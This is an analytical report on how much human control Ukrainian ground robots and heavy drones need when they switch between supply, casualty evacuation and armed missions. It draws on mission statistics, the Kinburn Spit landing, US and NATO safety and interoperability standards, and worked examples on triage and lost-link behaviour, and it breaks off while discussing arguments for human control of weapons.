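# Human control of autonomous platforms used for rescue, supply and strike

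## One platform, several missions: the background

An unmanned ground vehicle, or ground robot, is a wheeled or tracked machine that travels with nobody aboard. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukrainian units use ground robots to carry supplies to forward positions and bring back the wounded, and some units also mount machine guns on them. Heavy drones and uncrewed boats do a similar range of work. This versatility makes it harder to write rules on military autonomy. Few people dispute that humans must keep some control over these machines, but there is much less agreement on whether the amount of control should depend on the job a machine is doing or on what it is able to do.

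Suppose a Ukrainian brigade owns one tracked robot. On Monday it carries water to a dugout near the front. On Tuesday it takes a stretcher to the same dugout and brings back a wounded soldier. On Wednesday it goes out with a machine gun.

The brigade's robot is invented, but many similar robots exist. One is the TerMIT, a tracked robot that Ukraine's defence ministry has approved for its forces. It weighs 280 kilograms, carries 300 kilograms, moves at 10 kilometres an hour and costs from $12,000, according to the manufacturer's figures in the Odessa Journal. One soldier's unit sent a single TerMIT on 18 supply runs in a month, for 88.5 hours on the move, according to his account in a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Another is the ZMIY, which the Ukrainian company RoverTech configures for supply, evacuation, demining, firefighting or combat support, according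 to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*. One version carries a Browning heavy machine gun. The gun makes up a large part of an armed robot's price. A third maker, DevDroid, charges Ukraine's military about $30,000 for an average robot and $50,000 for one with a Browning, according to The Independent's *Ukraine's land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia*.

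### What changes when the robot changes jobs

The platform is the vehicle itself, with its chassis, motors, battery and link to the operator. The payload is whatever the platform carries for a mission. Navigation software, on robots that have it, steers the vehicle to a given destination. Weapon control is the equipment and software that aim and fire a gun.

| | Monday: water | Tuesday: wounded soldier | Wednesday: machine gun |
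|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Tracked chassis | Same chassis | Same chassis |
| Payload | Water containers | Stretcher | Gun, ammunition, mount and gun camera |
| Navigation software | None, or a simple autopilot | As on Monday, with a new route | As on Monday, with a new route |
| Weapon control | None | None | Gunner's console, a link to the gun, perhaps aiming software |

Between Monday and Tuesday the crew swaps one load for another, and the driver presumably goes more slowly over rough ground. Both trips are benign missions, meaning that the platform applies no force. Wednesday's conversion is bigger, but a brigade workshop can do it without a factory. The gun comes as a separate unit. A soldier of Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade described one such unit, the Wolly, in Ukrinform's *Mykolaiv Territorial Defense troops test Wolly remote fire control module*. It consists of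 a weapon and a surveillance camera, fits on a ground robot or a tripod, and can be operated by a gunner from cover through a cable. An earlier turret, the Shablya, has a video camera and a thermal imager and can hit targets up to two kilometres away. Odessa Journal's *Drone Army Reinforcement* describes the robot that goes with it, the Rys, as carrying turrets "or other equipment" to where soldiers want them.

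An armed ground robot is often two machines, a vehicle and a weapon system mounted on it. The driver uses the same controls whether or not the weapon is fitted, and the gunner has a separate set. Ukraine's government encourages this kind of assembly. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 7,000 missions in January* (2026) describes a plan for the year to let units buy modules and components and configure their robots for particular missions.

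A change of software can be harder to spot than a change of payload. Ukrainian firms are developing target recognition and navigation as standalone modules, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Each module is a compact chip with preloaded software, sometimes paired with a camera, and can be fitted to a small attack drone, a long-range drone or the turret of a ground robot. Someone looking at an armed robot from the outside can see its gun but will find it much harder to tell whether a person or a chip is aiming it.

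The quickest way to turn a supply robot into a weapon is to load its deck with explosives rather than mount a gun. The operator then drives the robot into an enemy position and detonates the load. Ukrainian units were doing this by 2025, when Small Wars Journal (2025) listed "kamikaze strikes" among the main uses of ground robots, after supply, evacuation and engineering.

A role change is a switch from a benign mission to an armed one, or back. How easily a platform can make one depends on its installed and convertible capabilities. Installed capability is what the platform can do as equipped, including any functions that are switched off. Convertible capability is what it could do after a change of payload or software that its users can make themselves. On Monday the brigade's robot has no installed means of shooting anyone, but its convertible capability has included firing a machine gun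 since the brigade bought it.

### Three ways to control a machine

A person can control a machine by operating it, approving its actions or supervising it. An operator directs each movement, which is how most Ukrainian supply robots work. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* opens with a night run in which a robot called the Tarhan carries nearly 200 kilograms of food and ammunition while a soldier dozens of kilometres away steers it using a camera feed. With approval, the machine works out its next act and waits for a person to say yes. With supervision, the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Writers on military autonomy often call approval "human in the loop" and supervision "human on the loop".

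When the link to the machine fails, a robot that someone is operating stops or does whatever its makers programmed it to do. A robot that needs approval waits, and a supervised robot carries on unsupervised until the link returns. Links often fail at the front. Jamming, bad weather and rough ground all interrupt radio, while a fibre-optic cable resists jamming but limits the robot's range, and shrapnel can cut it (RAND, *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*, 2026). In March 2026 a robot near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to fetch one casualty over a route of about 12 kilometres each way. A small attack drone hit the robot and its operators briefly lost contact with it, but the soldier survived (Bidochko, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, 2026).

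The kind of control can also differ between functions on the same machine, so a robot can drive itself while a person fires its gun. If Wednesday's robot had an autopilot, the crew would mark a firing point on a map and supervise while the software steered there by sending commands to the motors. The gunner would still operate the weapon, using the turret's camera to pick a target and a console to fire. The robot's builders would not have to connect the steering software to the trigger.

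In debates about autonomous weapons, selecting a target and applying force to it are called critical functions. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention; the US defence department's directive on autonomy in weapons uses nearly the same words. A self-driving robot with a human gunner therefore falls outside the definition. A robot whose turret finds its own targets and fires at them is an autonomous weapon system, even if a soldier steers the vehicle with a joystick for the whole route. Calling a vehicle "autonomous" or "remote-controlled" therefore doesn't establish whether a human controls its gun.

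Aiming aids make the line between human and machine control harder to draw. Many turrets have software that detects and follows targets while a person controls the trigger. The person applies the force, but if the software outlines one figure on the screen and the gunner, with a second or two to decide, accepts the outline, it is less clear who selected the target. The answer might differ between two crews with identical equipment, depending on how closely each gunner looks.

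In Ukraine, automation on ground robots has advanced further in finding targets than in driving. According to the RAND commentary, the machines are still mostly remotely operated, and their autonomy tends to be limited to specific tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. Driving is hard to automate on a battlefield because software that can follow lane markings has little to guide it in a shelled field. The computers it needs must either be on board, which makes the robot more expensive, or stay behind and depend on the same fragile link as the remote operator. Flying is easier to automate, and Defense One (2026) reported that a small attack drone can fly itself to waypoints, circle, and reconnect after a brief loss of signal, whereas ground robots need constant attention. John Hardie of the Foundation for the Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told reporters that Ukrainians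 had experimented with autonomous navigation on the ground, but "I don't think they're there yet".

### How many missions, and of what kind

Ground robots spread in Ukraine because small drones made the last stretch before the front too dangerous for trucks and pickups. Supplies still have to get through, and a RoverTech director told UNITED24 Media that one robot can carry a 500-kilogram load that might otherwise take up to ten soldiers with heavy packs.

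Units log their robot missions in Delta, the military's situational-awareness software, and the defence ministry publishes the totals. Monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to 19,969 in July, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). Another 15,729 in the first 20 days of August brought the year's total to just under 102,000. The ministry's *Robots at work* (2026) put the full August count at 25,143. Units completed a record 31,398 missions in October, as Farrell (2026) reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. By the end of that month the year's total had passed 171,000, according to ministry figures reported in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers' Lives*.

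These totals are good evidence that robot use grew, but they reveal little about what the robots were doing. In its August and September announcements, the ministry called all of the missions "logistics and evacuation". Farrell says the October total includes logistics and evacuation, and lists strikes, reconnaissance, minelaying and launching drones among the robots' other work. The ministry either leaves armed missions out of the count or includes them under a gentler label, and in both cases readers can't tell from the published number what share of missions involved combat. Units also earn points for each successful mission, which they can spend on equipment, so they have a reason to log every mission, including routine water deliveries.

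The best figures on how ground robots are used come from one formation, the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of them. Bidochko writes that about 95 percent of the brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. In *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War* (Koval, 2026; Glovo is a delivery app), Viktor "Stark" Pavlov, an officer of that battalion, also puts logistics at about 95 percent, with engineering and combat making up the rest. This is weak confirmation, because Bidochko's figure appears to come from another interview with Pavlov. Khartiia, a formation that carried out an early all-robot assault in 2024, also told its readers that logistics remains the main role, but Bidochko reports no percentage from it.

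An older figure, reported by Small Wars Journal, is different. In 2025 Volodymyr Rovenskyi, an officer of Ukraine's ground forces, said that supply and evacuation made up 47 percent of robot missions. The mix may have changed since then as production grew. One well-equipped brigade may also differ from the rest of the army, or the two officers may have classified engineering work differently. It is therefore safest to apply the 2 percent figure only to the 3rd Assault Brigade in 2026.

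If 2 percent held across the whole army, October alone would have had more than 600 armed missions. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* suggests far fewer, with a September report of "dozens" of assaults by remotely operated robots fitted with turrets. The gap may reflect different definitions, since "combat" can also include robots filled with explosives and robots that guard a position. One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days, according to the Lowy Institute. In November 2026 Russian sources described 28 armed robots, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, in one Ukrainian attack near Lyman, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. If that account is right, the attack used more armed robots in one day than many brigades would send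 out in months.

Supply missions are also growing, and the robots are getting bigger. The ministry had contracted for more than 22,000 ground robots by August, nearly twice the total for all of 2025. Ukraine's National Guard has received a car-sized robot that can haul 1.5 tons or evacuate three casualties at once, according to *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026). The mission counts cannot show whether a large fleet bought for supply makes armed use more likely, a drift that critics call capability creep.

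### The Kinburn landing and the heavy drones

Kinburn Spit is a narrow strip of land at the mouth of the Dnipro, which Russian forces occupied in 2022. Ukrainian commandos raided it in August 2024. In July 2026 the 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade used an uncrewed boat to land a wheeled robot armed with a 7.62 mm machine gun. The boat ran up onto the beach and lowered a ramp, and the robot drove ashore and opened fire on a target inland. The brigade said it knew of no earlier combat mission of this kind anywhere, according to LB.ua's *Ukrainian forces deploy machine gun-equipped ground drone to Kinburn Spit* (2026).

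The robot was closely related to Wednesday's. Newdick (2026) writes in *Ukraine Lands Armed Robot Ashore In Russian-Held Territory Via Drone Boat* that it appears to belong to the Rys family, which Ukrainian units already use widely for supply and casualty evacuation. Bidochko identifies its weapon as a Wolly, the module that fits equally well on a tripod. The 123rd Brigade had been mounting weapons on general-purpose robots for some time. One of its platoon commanders said in Ukrinform's *Platoon commander explains how Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defense Brigade adapts ground drones* that its other machines include a multipurpose TerMIT with a 40 mm grenade launcher.

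The landing is harder to judge as a military achievement. LB.ua reported that the robot immediately engaged Russian forces. But the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, had reported in June that Russian troops had left the spit, and Newdick found it unclear whether any had returned. He suggests that the mission may have been reconnaissance, a demonstration, or both. The brigade announced the landing on 13 July without saying when it took place, and it is not known whether anyone recovered the robot.

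The boat is harder to classify than the gun. It carried a weapon but applied no force itself, so under the definition given earlier its crossing was a benign mission, like a delivery of ammunition. RBC-Ukraine's *Українські морпіхи вперше доставили робота-камікадзе на лівий берег Дніпра повітрям* reports a similar case that followed in November, when Ukrainian marines delivered an explosive-laden ground robot across the Dnipro by air. Many people would hesitate to call either trip benign, but a rule that sorts missions by what the platform does still has to classify them.

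Heavy aerial drones have taken over much of the same transport work. Bidochko writes that they now bring almost all of the food, ammunition and water to some of the most forward positions. The 3rd Assault Brigade supplies its forward positions entirely with ground robots and large Vampire multirotor drones, which together move up to 40 tons a week for five battalions, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's war logistics go robotic in battle zones*. Newdick (2026) reported in *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield* that footage appeared in October 2026 of a six-rotor drone lifting a wounded soldier out of the danger area, which would be a world first.

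### Which of these machines drive themselves

Much of the coverage blurs the difference between autonomous and remotely operated robots. TechUkraine's *Ukraine's Frontline Goes Autonomous* is an ordinary monthly count of ground-robot missions, most of them supply runs with a person at the controls. *Ukraine Deploys AI-Enabled Robotic Assault on Kinburn Spit* (2026), an entry in an OECD incident database, has "AI-enabled" in its title but describes the robot as "remotely operated". An AI system wrote that entry, so it is weak evidence, but many human writers make the same mistake.

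People drive the supply and evacuation robots. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads ground robotics at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, told UNITED24 Media that the operator controls the platform remotely and makes the key decisions during the mission. The amphibious UNEX robot is one partial exception. According to the Odessa Journal, it has a programmable autopilot as well as radio control, and its makers offer it in supply, evacuation, demining and combat versions. That report does not show whether soldiers trust the autopilot on a mined road at night. Remote driving also takes more labour than the word "unmanned" suggests. According to another Lowy Institute commentary, each mission typically needs a team of soldiers to supervise and support it.

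Armed ground robots also have human drivers and, by most accounts, human gunners. It is unclear what their software does between the camera and the trigger. Newdick writes that Rys robots typically carry artificial intelligence that "assists with autonomous target detection, tracking, and engagement". That phrase could describe a sight that draws boxes around people or a gun that needs no one to fire it. Nothing in the brigade's account of Kinburn suggests the second. RBC-Ukraine's *ЗСУ провели унікальну операцію на Кінбурнській косі* (2026), which relayed the brigade's announcement, called the boat a "controlled" sea platform. This suggests that a person steered it but doesn't rule out an autopilot for the crossing.

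Aerial drones can move more independently. Small attack drones already fly between waypoints unaided, and heavy cargo drones could probably do the same, since they also fly through open sky. Casualty-lifting drones are a more delicate case because a person hangs underneath.

*Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series*, from the Transatlantic Dialogue Center, describes Ukraine's stated aim as what Ukrainians call "Level 4", in which most processes run automatically but a human operator always makes the final decision to move, fire or detonate. Small Wars Journal likewise describes a deliberate limit on autonomy, adopted because civilians still live in contested areas. Read literally, Level 4 would require a human decision before a robot sets off with water as well as before it shoots. Few armies would want to do that for 30,000 missions a month, and whether they should have to depends on which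 of two standards they adopt.

Under a task standard, the human control required depends on what the platform is doing on a given mission, so the brigade's robot would face lighter rules when carrying water on Monday than when carrying a gun on Wednesday. Under a capability standard, it depends on what the platform is able to do, whatever its present mission, so strict rules could apply even on Monday because the robot can carry a gun.

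## How much human control rescue and supply missions need in themselves

Even if nobody could ever mount a gun on the brigade's robot, it would still move at night among tired and injured people, and if it resembles a TerMIT, it would weigh 580 kilograms fully loaded. The demand for meaningful human control concerns the use of force, so it doesn't cover the robot's water and stretcher runs. Any case for human control of these runs has to rest on the risk of accidents and of bad decisions about the wounded. If that case is weak, a task standard could free most robot missions from close supervision, but if it is strong, a supply robot will need a good deal of control under either standard.

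### How an unarmed robot can kill

A TerMIT is slow enough for a healthy soldier to step out of its way, but it could run over a wounded man lying in the dark. It can also tip over on a slope with a patient on its stretcher, or slide into a crater and trap him there.

A robot whose autopilot relies on a false position may deliver ammunition, or a wounded soldier, to the enemy. Sometimes the enemy causes the navigation error. The glossary of STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for drone control systems, defines "meaconing" as receiving radio beacon signals and rebroadcasting them on the same frequency to confuse navigation. A remote driver can also get lost without enemy interference when one ruined tree line looks much like the next.

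Carrying a patient involves hazards that carrying water doesn't. Straps can come loose, and no medic is on board to stop bleeding. If the link fails and the robot halts, the patient lies in the open until someone restores contact or walks out to him. The time of departure can also matter. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* that in autumn 2026 a wounded Ukrainian guardsman needed more than a litre of blood at his position before a robot could carry him 14 kilometres to safer ground. He might well have died if the robot had left as soon as he was on its stretcher.

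Patients also die when no robot comes. An interviewee in *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, said that soldiers wait a week on average for evacuation, that some wait a month, and that some die despite fluids and pain relief. Sending people instead can add to the casualties. In one case, a drone hit an armoured vehicle on its way to a wounded soldier and killed the driver, and six more people were injured in later attempts to reach the same soldier. Anyone who proposes keeping robots at base until someone can supervise them perfectly has to account for such deaths and injuries.

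### Control differs from one function to the next

A casualty mission involves at least five kinds of decision, and they leave very different amounts of time for a person to think.

Triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency and by how much each would gain from care, happens before the robot moves, and so does most route planning. Software can compare slopes and known minefields, but an officer may know that a neighbouring unit laid new mines last night. Both decisions take minutes to make and hours to carry out, so having a person approve them adds little delay.

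Someone has to be present for loading. A remote operator may see a strap on camera but can't tell whether it is tight, so human control at this stage means that a soldier checks the strap by hand and clearly signals when the robot may go.

Driving needs too many small corrections for a person to approve each one, so a person must either steer or supervise. Supervision can be very close. After a Russian drone hit a house in September 2026, Ukraine's K-2 brigade sent a robot that usually hauls ammunition to carry out the wounded civilians, and soldiers walked the entire route with it (Mukhina, 2026, *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people*). Walking with the robot gives excellent control, but it puts people back on the road that the robot was supposed to keep them off.

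Aborting a mission is difficult because it is often necessary when the operator has lost contact. Someone has to decide in advance whether to abort, or leave the decision to the machine.

### Rating software by the harm it could do

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's 2012 system-safety standard, sets out a method for deciding how carefully to check the software behind functions like these. The standard covers any defence system, armed or not. The department's earlier *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) pairs the 882 series with advice specific to unmanned machines.

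Engineers usually rate a hazard by how bad it would be and how likely it is. For a brake, they can estimate the likelihood from past failures. Most software is specific to its application and has no such history, so instead of likelihood the standard uses how much control the software has over the hardware. Smith's conference presentation *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) laid out the process in four steps.

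Engineers begin with a hazard, such as "robot runs over a person", and rate its severity. A hazard that could cause death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million is Catastrophic. One that could cause permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or lead to a loss of at least $1 million is Critical. A Marginal hazard could cause an injury that makes someone miss a day's work, or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything less is Negligible. The scale also has environmental thresholds.

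They then place the software in one of five control categories. In category 1, "Autonomous", the software controls hardware and nobody can reliably detect a fault and intervene before it causes harm. Category 2, "Semi-Autonomous", leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. It also includes displays that an operator must act on at once to prevent an accident. In category 3, a person has to complete the command, and independent backups guard against each hazard. Category 4 software informs decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to prevent an accident. Category 5 software does not affect safety.

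The third step combines the two ratings into a criticality index, where 1 calls for the most work:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-Autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant Fault Tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No Safety Impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety analysis or testing.

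The last step is to check whether the team did the work. If it did, engineers use the results to reassess the hazard. If it didn't, they record a risk from High (index 1) to Low (index 4), and the programme manager either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal case for accepting the risk.

A safety engineer might rate a casualty robot like this, though another could defend different entries:

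| Function | Arrangement | Worst harm | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Operator steers by live video | Death | 2 | 1 |
| Self-driving, link working | Operator watches and has an independent stop button | Death | 2 | 1 |
| Self-driving, link lost | Nobody can intervene | Death | 1 | 1 |
| Route choice | Software proposes, officer checks against separate mine reports | Death | 3 | 2 |
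| Loading | Sensor checks straps, medic checks them by hand anyway | Death | 4 | 3 |
| Triage, advisory | Software ranks, medic decides using independent reports | Death | 3 | 2 |
| Triage, automatic | Software ranks casualties and dispatches the robot | Death | 1 | 1 |
| Aborting after link loss | Software stops, returns or goes on | Death | 1 | 1 |
| Maintenance log | Robot uploads running hours after the mission | None | 5 | 5 |

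Remote driving gets the same index as driving with nobody in control. A person makes the steering decisions instead of software, but the video link becomes safety-critical. The operator sees only what the software shows, so if the picture freezes for two seconds near a trench, the robot can hit someone while the operator believes the way is clear.

Approval lowers the index only if it is a real check. An officer who relies on the same faulty map as the planner when approving a route adds no independent safeguard. The route software would then belong in category 2, with an index of 1.

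The driving software needs index 1 work for Monday's water run as well as for the stretcher, because few crews in a war could rule out a death. Soldiers load the robot at one end of the route and unload it at the other, and someone may be lying in between. If the robot fell into a ravine with nobody near, it would cost the brigade only some water and a machine worth perhaps $12,000. That loss is Negligible and would give an index of 4 even for fully autonomous driving.

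The index determines how thoroughly engineers must check software, not how many people should watch the robot. On that question, the standard ranks safety measures from best to worst. Designing the hazard out comes first, followed by changing the design to reduce the risk, adding protective devices, and adding warnings. Training and procedures come last, and the standard advises against using them as the only protection against Catastrophic or Critical hazards. Ordering an operator to watch the screen for 12 hours is a procedure, so it ranks below a protective device such as a bumper that cuts the motors, which works even when the operator has dozed off.

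Two of the worst outcomes on a casualty mission fit the method badly. One is a robot delivering a living patient to the enemy. The severity scale doesn't mention capture, though an engineer could reasonably treat it as a risk of death. The other is a soldier dying because commanders judged the robot too risky to send. That death doesn't count as an accident, so it doesn't enter the matrix. The method covers only the dangers of using a robot, so someone has to weigh those separately against the dangers of not sending it.

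The standard is changing. The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), includes an amendment on reducing civilian harm. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in a set of Pentagon slides, *MIL-STD-882E*, that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a new edition.

### Separating the flight from the load

Heavy drones also raise the problem of who should control which part of the machine. STANAG 4586, which is meant to let one NATO country's control station work with another country's drone, defines five levels of interoperability. At Level 1 a station receives the drone's sensor data through another system, and at Level 2 it receives the data directly. At Level 3 it controls and monitors the payload. At Level 4 it controls and monitors the aircraft, except for launch and recovery, which make up Level 5.

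In Edition 3 of the agreement these levels are independent, so a pilot can control the aircraft while somebody else, perhaps in another unit, controls its payload. An older NATO slide, in FAS's *Interoperability Levels*, makes the levels cumulative, so a station with Level 4 controls the payload as well as the aircraft.

In the October footage reported by Newdick, a six-rotor drone lifted a wounded soldier. A pilot could fly that drone at Level 4 while a medic at the landing site controlled the harness at Level 3. The medic can see whether the patient has reached the ground, and the pilot may not be able to. But a patient swinging on a cable changes how the aircraft flies, and nobody should be able to open the harness 50 metres up, so the two controllers would need a lock that keeps it shut until the drone is down.

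A higher level doesn't mean more human control. A Level 4 station might have a pilot with a joystick or a program following waypoints, and the scale is unrelated to the "Level 4" of automation that Ukraine aims for. The scale is useful because it separates flying a machine from controlling its payload. NATO defines payload broadly enough to include sensors, weapons and pamphlets, and Edition 3 notes that the payloads on board don't affect Level 4. If a crew replaces the harness with a bomb, the pilot's level stays the same and the change affects Level 3.

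NATO's *STANAG 4586*, whose current edition dates from 2017, covers only aircraft. A newer agreement, STANAG 4817, began with maritime systems, and its drafters want it to work across all domains. It was in its final stages before possible ratification in October 2025, according to Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw* (2025).

### Evidence from the front and from a simulator

The Pokrovsk retrieval of March 2026 covered about 24 kilometres in 12 hours, an average of 2 kilometres an hour, slower than walking. Bidochko identifies the robot as a Bizon and writes that commanders had judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle. The commanders chose the route and the machine, but it is unclear what the robot did while out of contact after the drone strike, or whether the soldier was already aboard at that point.

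Another soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots on the way to him. The seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. If each lost robot cost about as much as a TerMIT, the brigade lost roughly $72,000 of equipment. Bidochko considers the loss justified when the alternative was to keep sending rescue teams over the same ground. The armoured-vehicle case, in which one person died and six were injured, supports her view.

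Successful rescues are more likely to make the news, however, and these two don't show how often robots fail. Losses seem to be common. *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that in August 2026 one evacuation took four robots, and that evacuation robots came under drone and artillery attack. Crews can't rely on whatever legal protection medical transport has.

*Feasibility of evacuation from the front line using unmanned ground vehicles* (Halme, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the losses in a simulator. In May and June 2024, 470 participants, most of them Finnish conscripts, fought 44 virtual skirmishes in which a platoon defended itself against a larger mechanised force with artillery. In each skirmish, three evacuation robots waited close behind the defenders. A soldier with extra medical training loaded the casualty onto a robot, which took him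 to a collection point about 500 metres from the front.

Enemy action or breakdowns put 70 of the 132 robots out of action, a loss rate of 53 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 44 to 62). The defenders began 46 evacuations. Of these, 22 succeeded and five failed because of enemy fire or faulty equipment, which gives the headline success rate of 81 percent. That rate leaves out seven evacuations that ran out of time and twelve others. The 22 confirmed successes are 48 percent of all 46 evacuations. The true success rate probably lies between the two figures, since a robot still on the road when time ran out hadn't necessarily failed.

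The experiment compared remotely operated robots with "autonomous" ones, but an officer secretly drove the autonomous ones too. Players could talk by radio to the operator of a remotely operated robot, but could give an "autonomous" one orders only through a tablet, such as "follow me". This is a sensible way to study how soldiers behave around a robot, but it can't show whether software would drive a patient more safely than a person would.

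Halme and colleagues conclude that evacuation robots should be cheap and carry only essential equipment, because crews will lose so many of them. This is in tension with the safety work described earlier. Backup sensors and an independent stop make a robot safer for its patient but also more expensive, and a brigade that can afford fewer robots will reach fewer patients.

### Choosing whom to fetch first

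When a round trip takes 12 hours, which patient the robot fetches first may determine who lives. For example, one robot might have to fetch two soldiers from different positions, one with a chest wound and one with a broken leg. The soldier with the chest wound has a 60 percent chance of living if he is fetched first and 10 percent if he waits. The soldier with the broken leg has a 90 percent chance if he is fetched first and 80 percent if he waits. Fetching the soldier with the chest wound first gives an expected 1.4 survivors (0.6 + 0.8), while fetching the other soldier first gives 1.0 (0.9 + 0.1).

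Now suppose the robot has only a 50 percent chance of surviving the road to the soldier with the chest wound, and that neither man will live without the robot. Going to him first gives 0.3 + 0.4, or 0.7 expected survivors. Going first to the man with the broken leg gives 0.9 + 0.05, or 0.95. The better order is reversed because of the danger on the road, although neither man's wound has changed.

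Software can do these sums instantly, but the percentages are hard to estimate because they depend on a frightened soldier's description of a wound over the radio and on a guess about enemy drones. The sums also count every survivor equally, which is a moral choice that a commander or medic might want to examine.

A good triage tool would have to identify the patients whom faster care could save. Halme and colleagues cite a study of battlefield deaths, 87.3 percent of which occurred before the casualty reached a medical facility. Doctors classed 75.7 percent of those early deaths as nonsurvivable. The rest, about 21 percent of all deaths in the study, were possibly preventable. Halme and colleagues' own experiment can't show whether software could find these patients, because human players located the casualties and the researchers considered the simulator's wounds too crude for conclusions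 about severity or survival. The two Ukrainian retrievals can't show this either, since each involved one known soldier.

None of this is evidence that software should make the choice alone, and asking a medic usually causes little delay. Five minutes of thought adds less than 1 percent to a 12-hour trip. The case for asking is weaker after a large attack, when dozens of reports arrive at once and a medic who reads them all first may hold up the robots. Even then, software could send the first robot to an obvious case while the medic reviews the other reports.

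### When the link fails

Requiring constant human control becomes dangerous when the requirement covers driving. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center calls connectivity the biggest operational constraint on ground robots, and notes that reliance on a single satellite-internet provider makes it worse. No crew can promise to control a robot at every moment, so in practice such a rule means the robot must stop whenever the crew can't control it.

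A robot that loses its link while carrying water should usually stop, because nobody's life depends on haste and even a 2 percent chance of killing someone is too high. If it is carrying a patient, the choice depends on three probabilities: that the link will return in time to save the patient, that the robot could bring the patient home on its own, and that it would kill someone else on the way. If lives count equally and at most one bystander is at risk, the robot should carry on when the second probability minus the third is greater than the first. With invented values of 50, 60 and 2 percent, it should carry on, because 60 minus 2 is greater than 50.

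Waiting may also be less safe than it sounds, because a stationary robot near the front is still a target. In the Finnish simulation, at most 46 robots can have started an evacuation, yet 70 were lost or damaged, so at least 24 of those had never set out with a patient.

Ukrainian ground robots still depend heavily on their drivers, so they may be unable to get home alone through shelled ground. Retracing the route to the last place with a signal is easier, because the robot has just covered that ground, and doing so could rescue some patients who would be stranded if the robot were set to stop instead.

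In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for this kind of delegation. They think the idea of meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, which doesn't suit capable robots or weak, delayed communication links. They would have a commander set the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, then let the machine act within them, much as Western armies try to do with junior officers.

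The comparison with junior officers is weak. A lieutenant who loses radio contact can work out what the commander would want, but Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several principles of this style of command. The charge of micromanagement is also too broad, since a person can have real control over a mission without approving every turn. Still, a stretcher run is a good candidate for their approach because a crew can write down most of the limits: a corridor to stay in, a line not to cross, a maximum speed and a time to turn back. The robot can't tell a patient from a water container unless someone enters which one it is carrying, so the crew would have to choose its lost-link behaviour again whenever the load changed.

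## Setting control by task

A crew that resets its robot's lost-link behaviour every time it swaps water for a patient is already applying a task standard on a small scale. The full standard ties human control in general to the present mission in the same way. The argument for this has four steps:

1. People must keep strict control of a machine that uses force, because of the moral and legal weight of killing and wounding.
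2. On a benign mission, the platform uses no force.
3. A benign mission therefore doesn't call for strict control.
4. Imposing strict control anyway wastes effort that could save lives.

Strict control here means the kind that diplomats and lawyers discuss for weapons, with a person choosing or at least approving each target.

Strict control is needed because of the risk of accidents as well as the use of force. The argument that benign missions don't need it therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that a supply run doesn't need the kind of control used for weapons. The run may still need plenty of control to prevent accidents. Supporters of the task standard can accept this, since the risk of an accident also varies with the task.

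The need to save lives is a strong argument against requiring someone to control a robot at every moment, but a weak one against requiring an officer to approve each mission. A rule requiring continuous control would strand patients whenever the link failed. Requiring approval would do far less harm. Suppose an officer had to spend ten minutes approving each of the 31,398 ground-robot missions that Ukrainian units completed in October 2026. That would take about 5,200 hours, or the work of roughly 30 people on 40-hour weeks, spread over a whole army. It is hard to believe that many patients would die for lack of those 30 people.

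### Why force gets special treatment

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini give three reasons for keeping people in charge of weapons. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic group that wants limits on autonomous weapons.

One reason for human control is that a person can catch the machine's mistakes. Image-recognition software sometimes fails in ways that a human would easily notice, and on a battlefield such a failure can make a civilian a target. Another reason is accountability, because a court can convict someone of a war crime only if that person had the required state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. When software picks the target, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may each be able to show that they lacked it. The third reason is that machines aren't moral agents,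 and only moral agents should make decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

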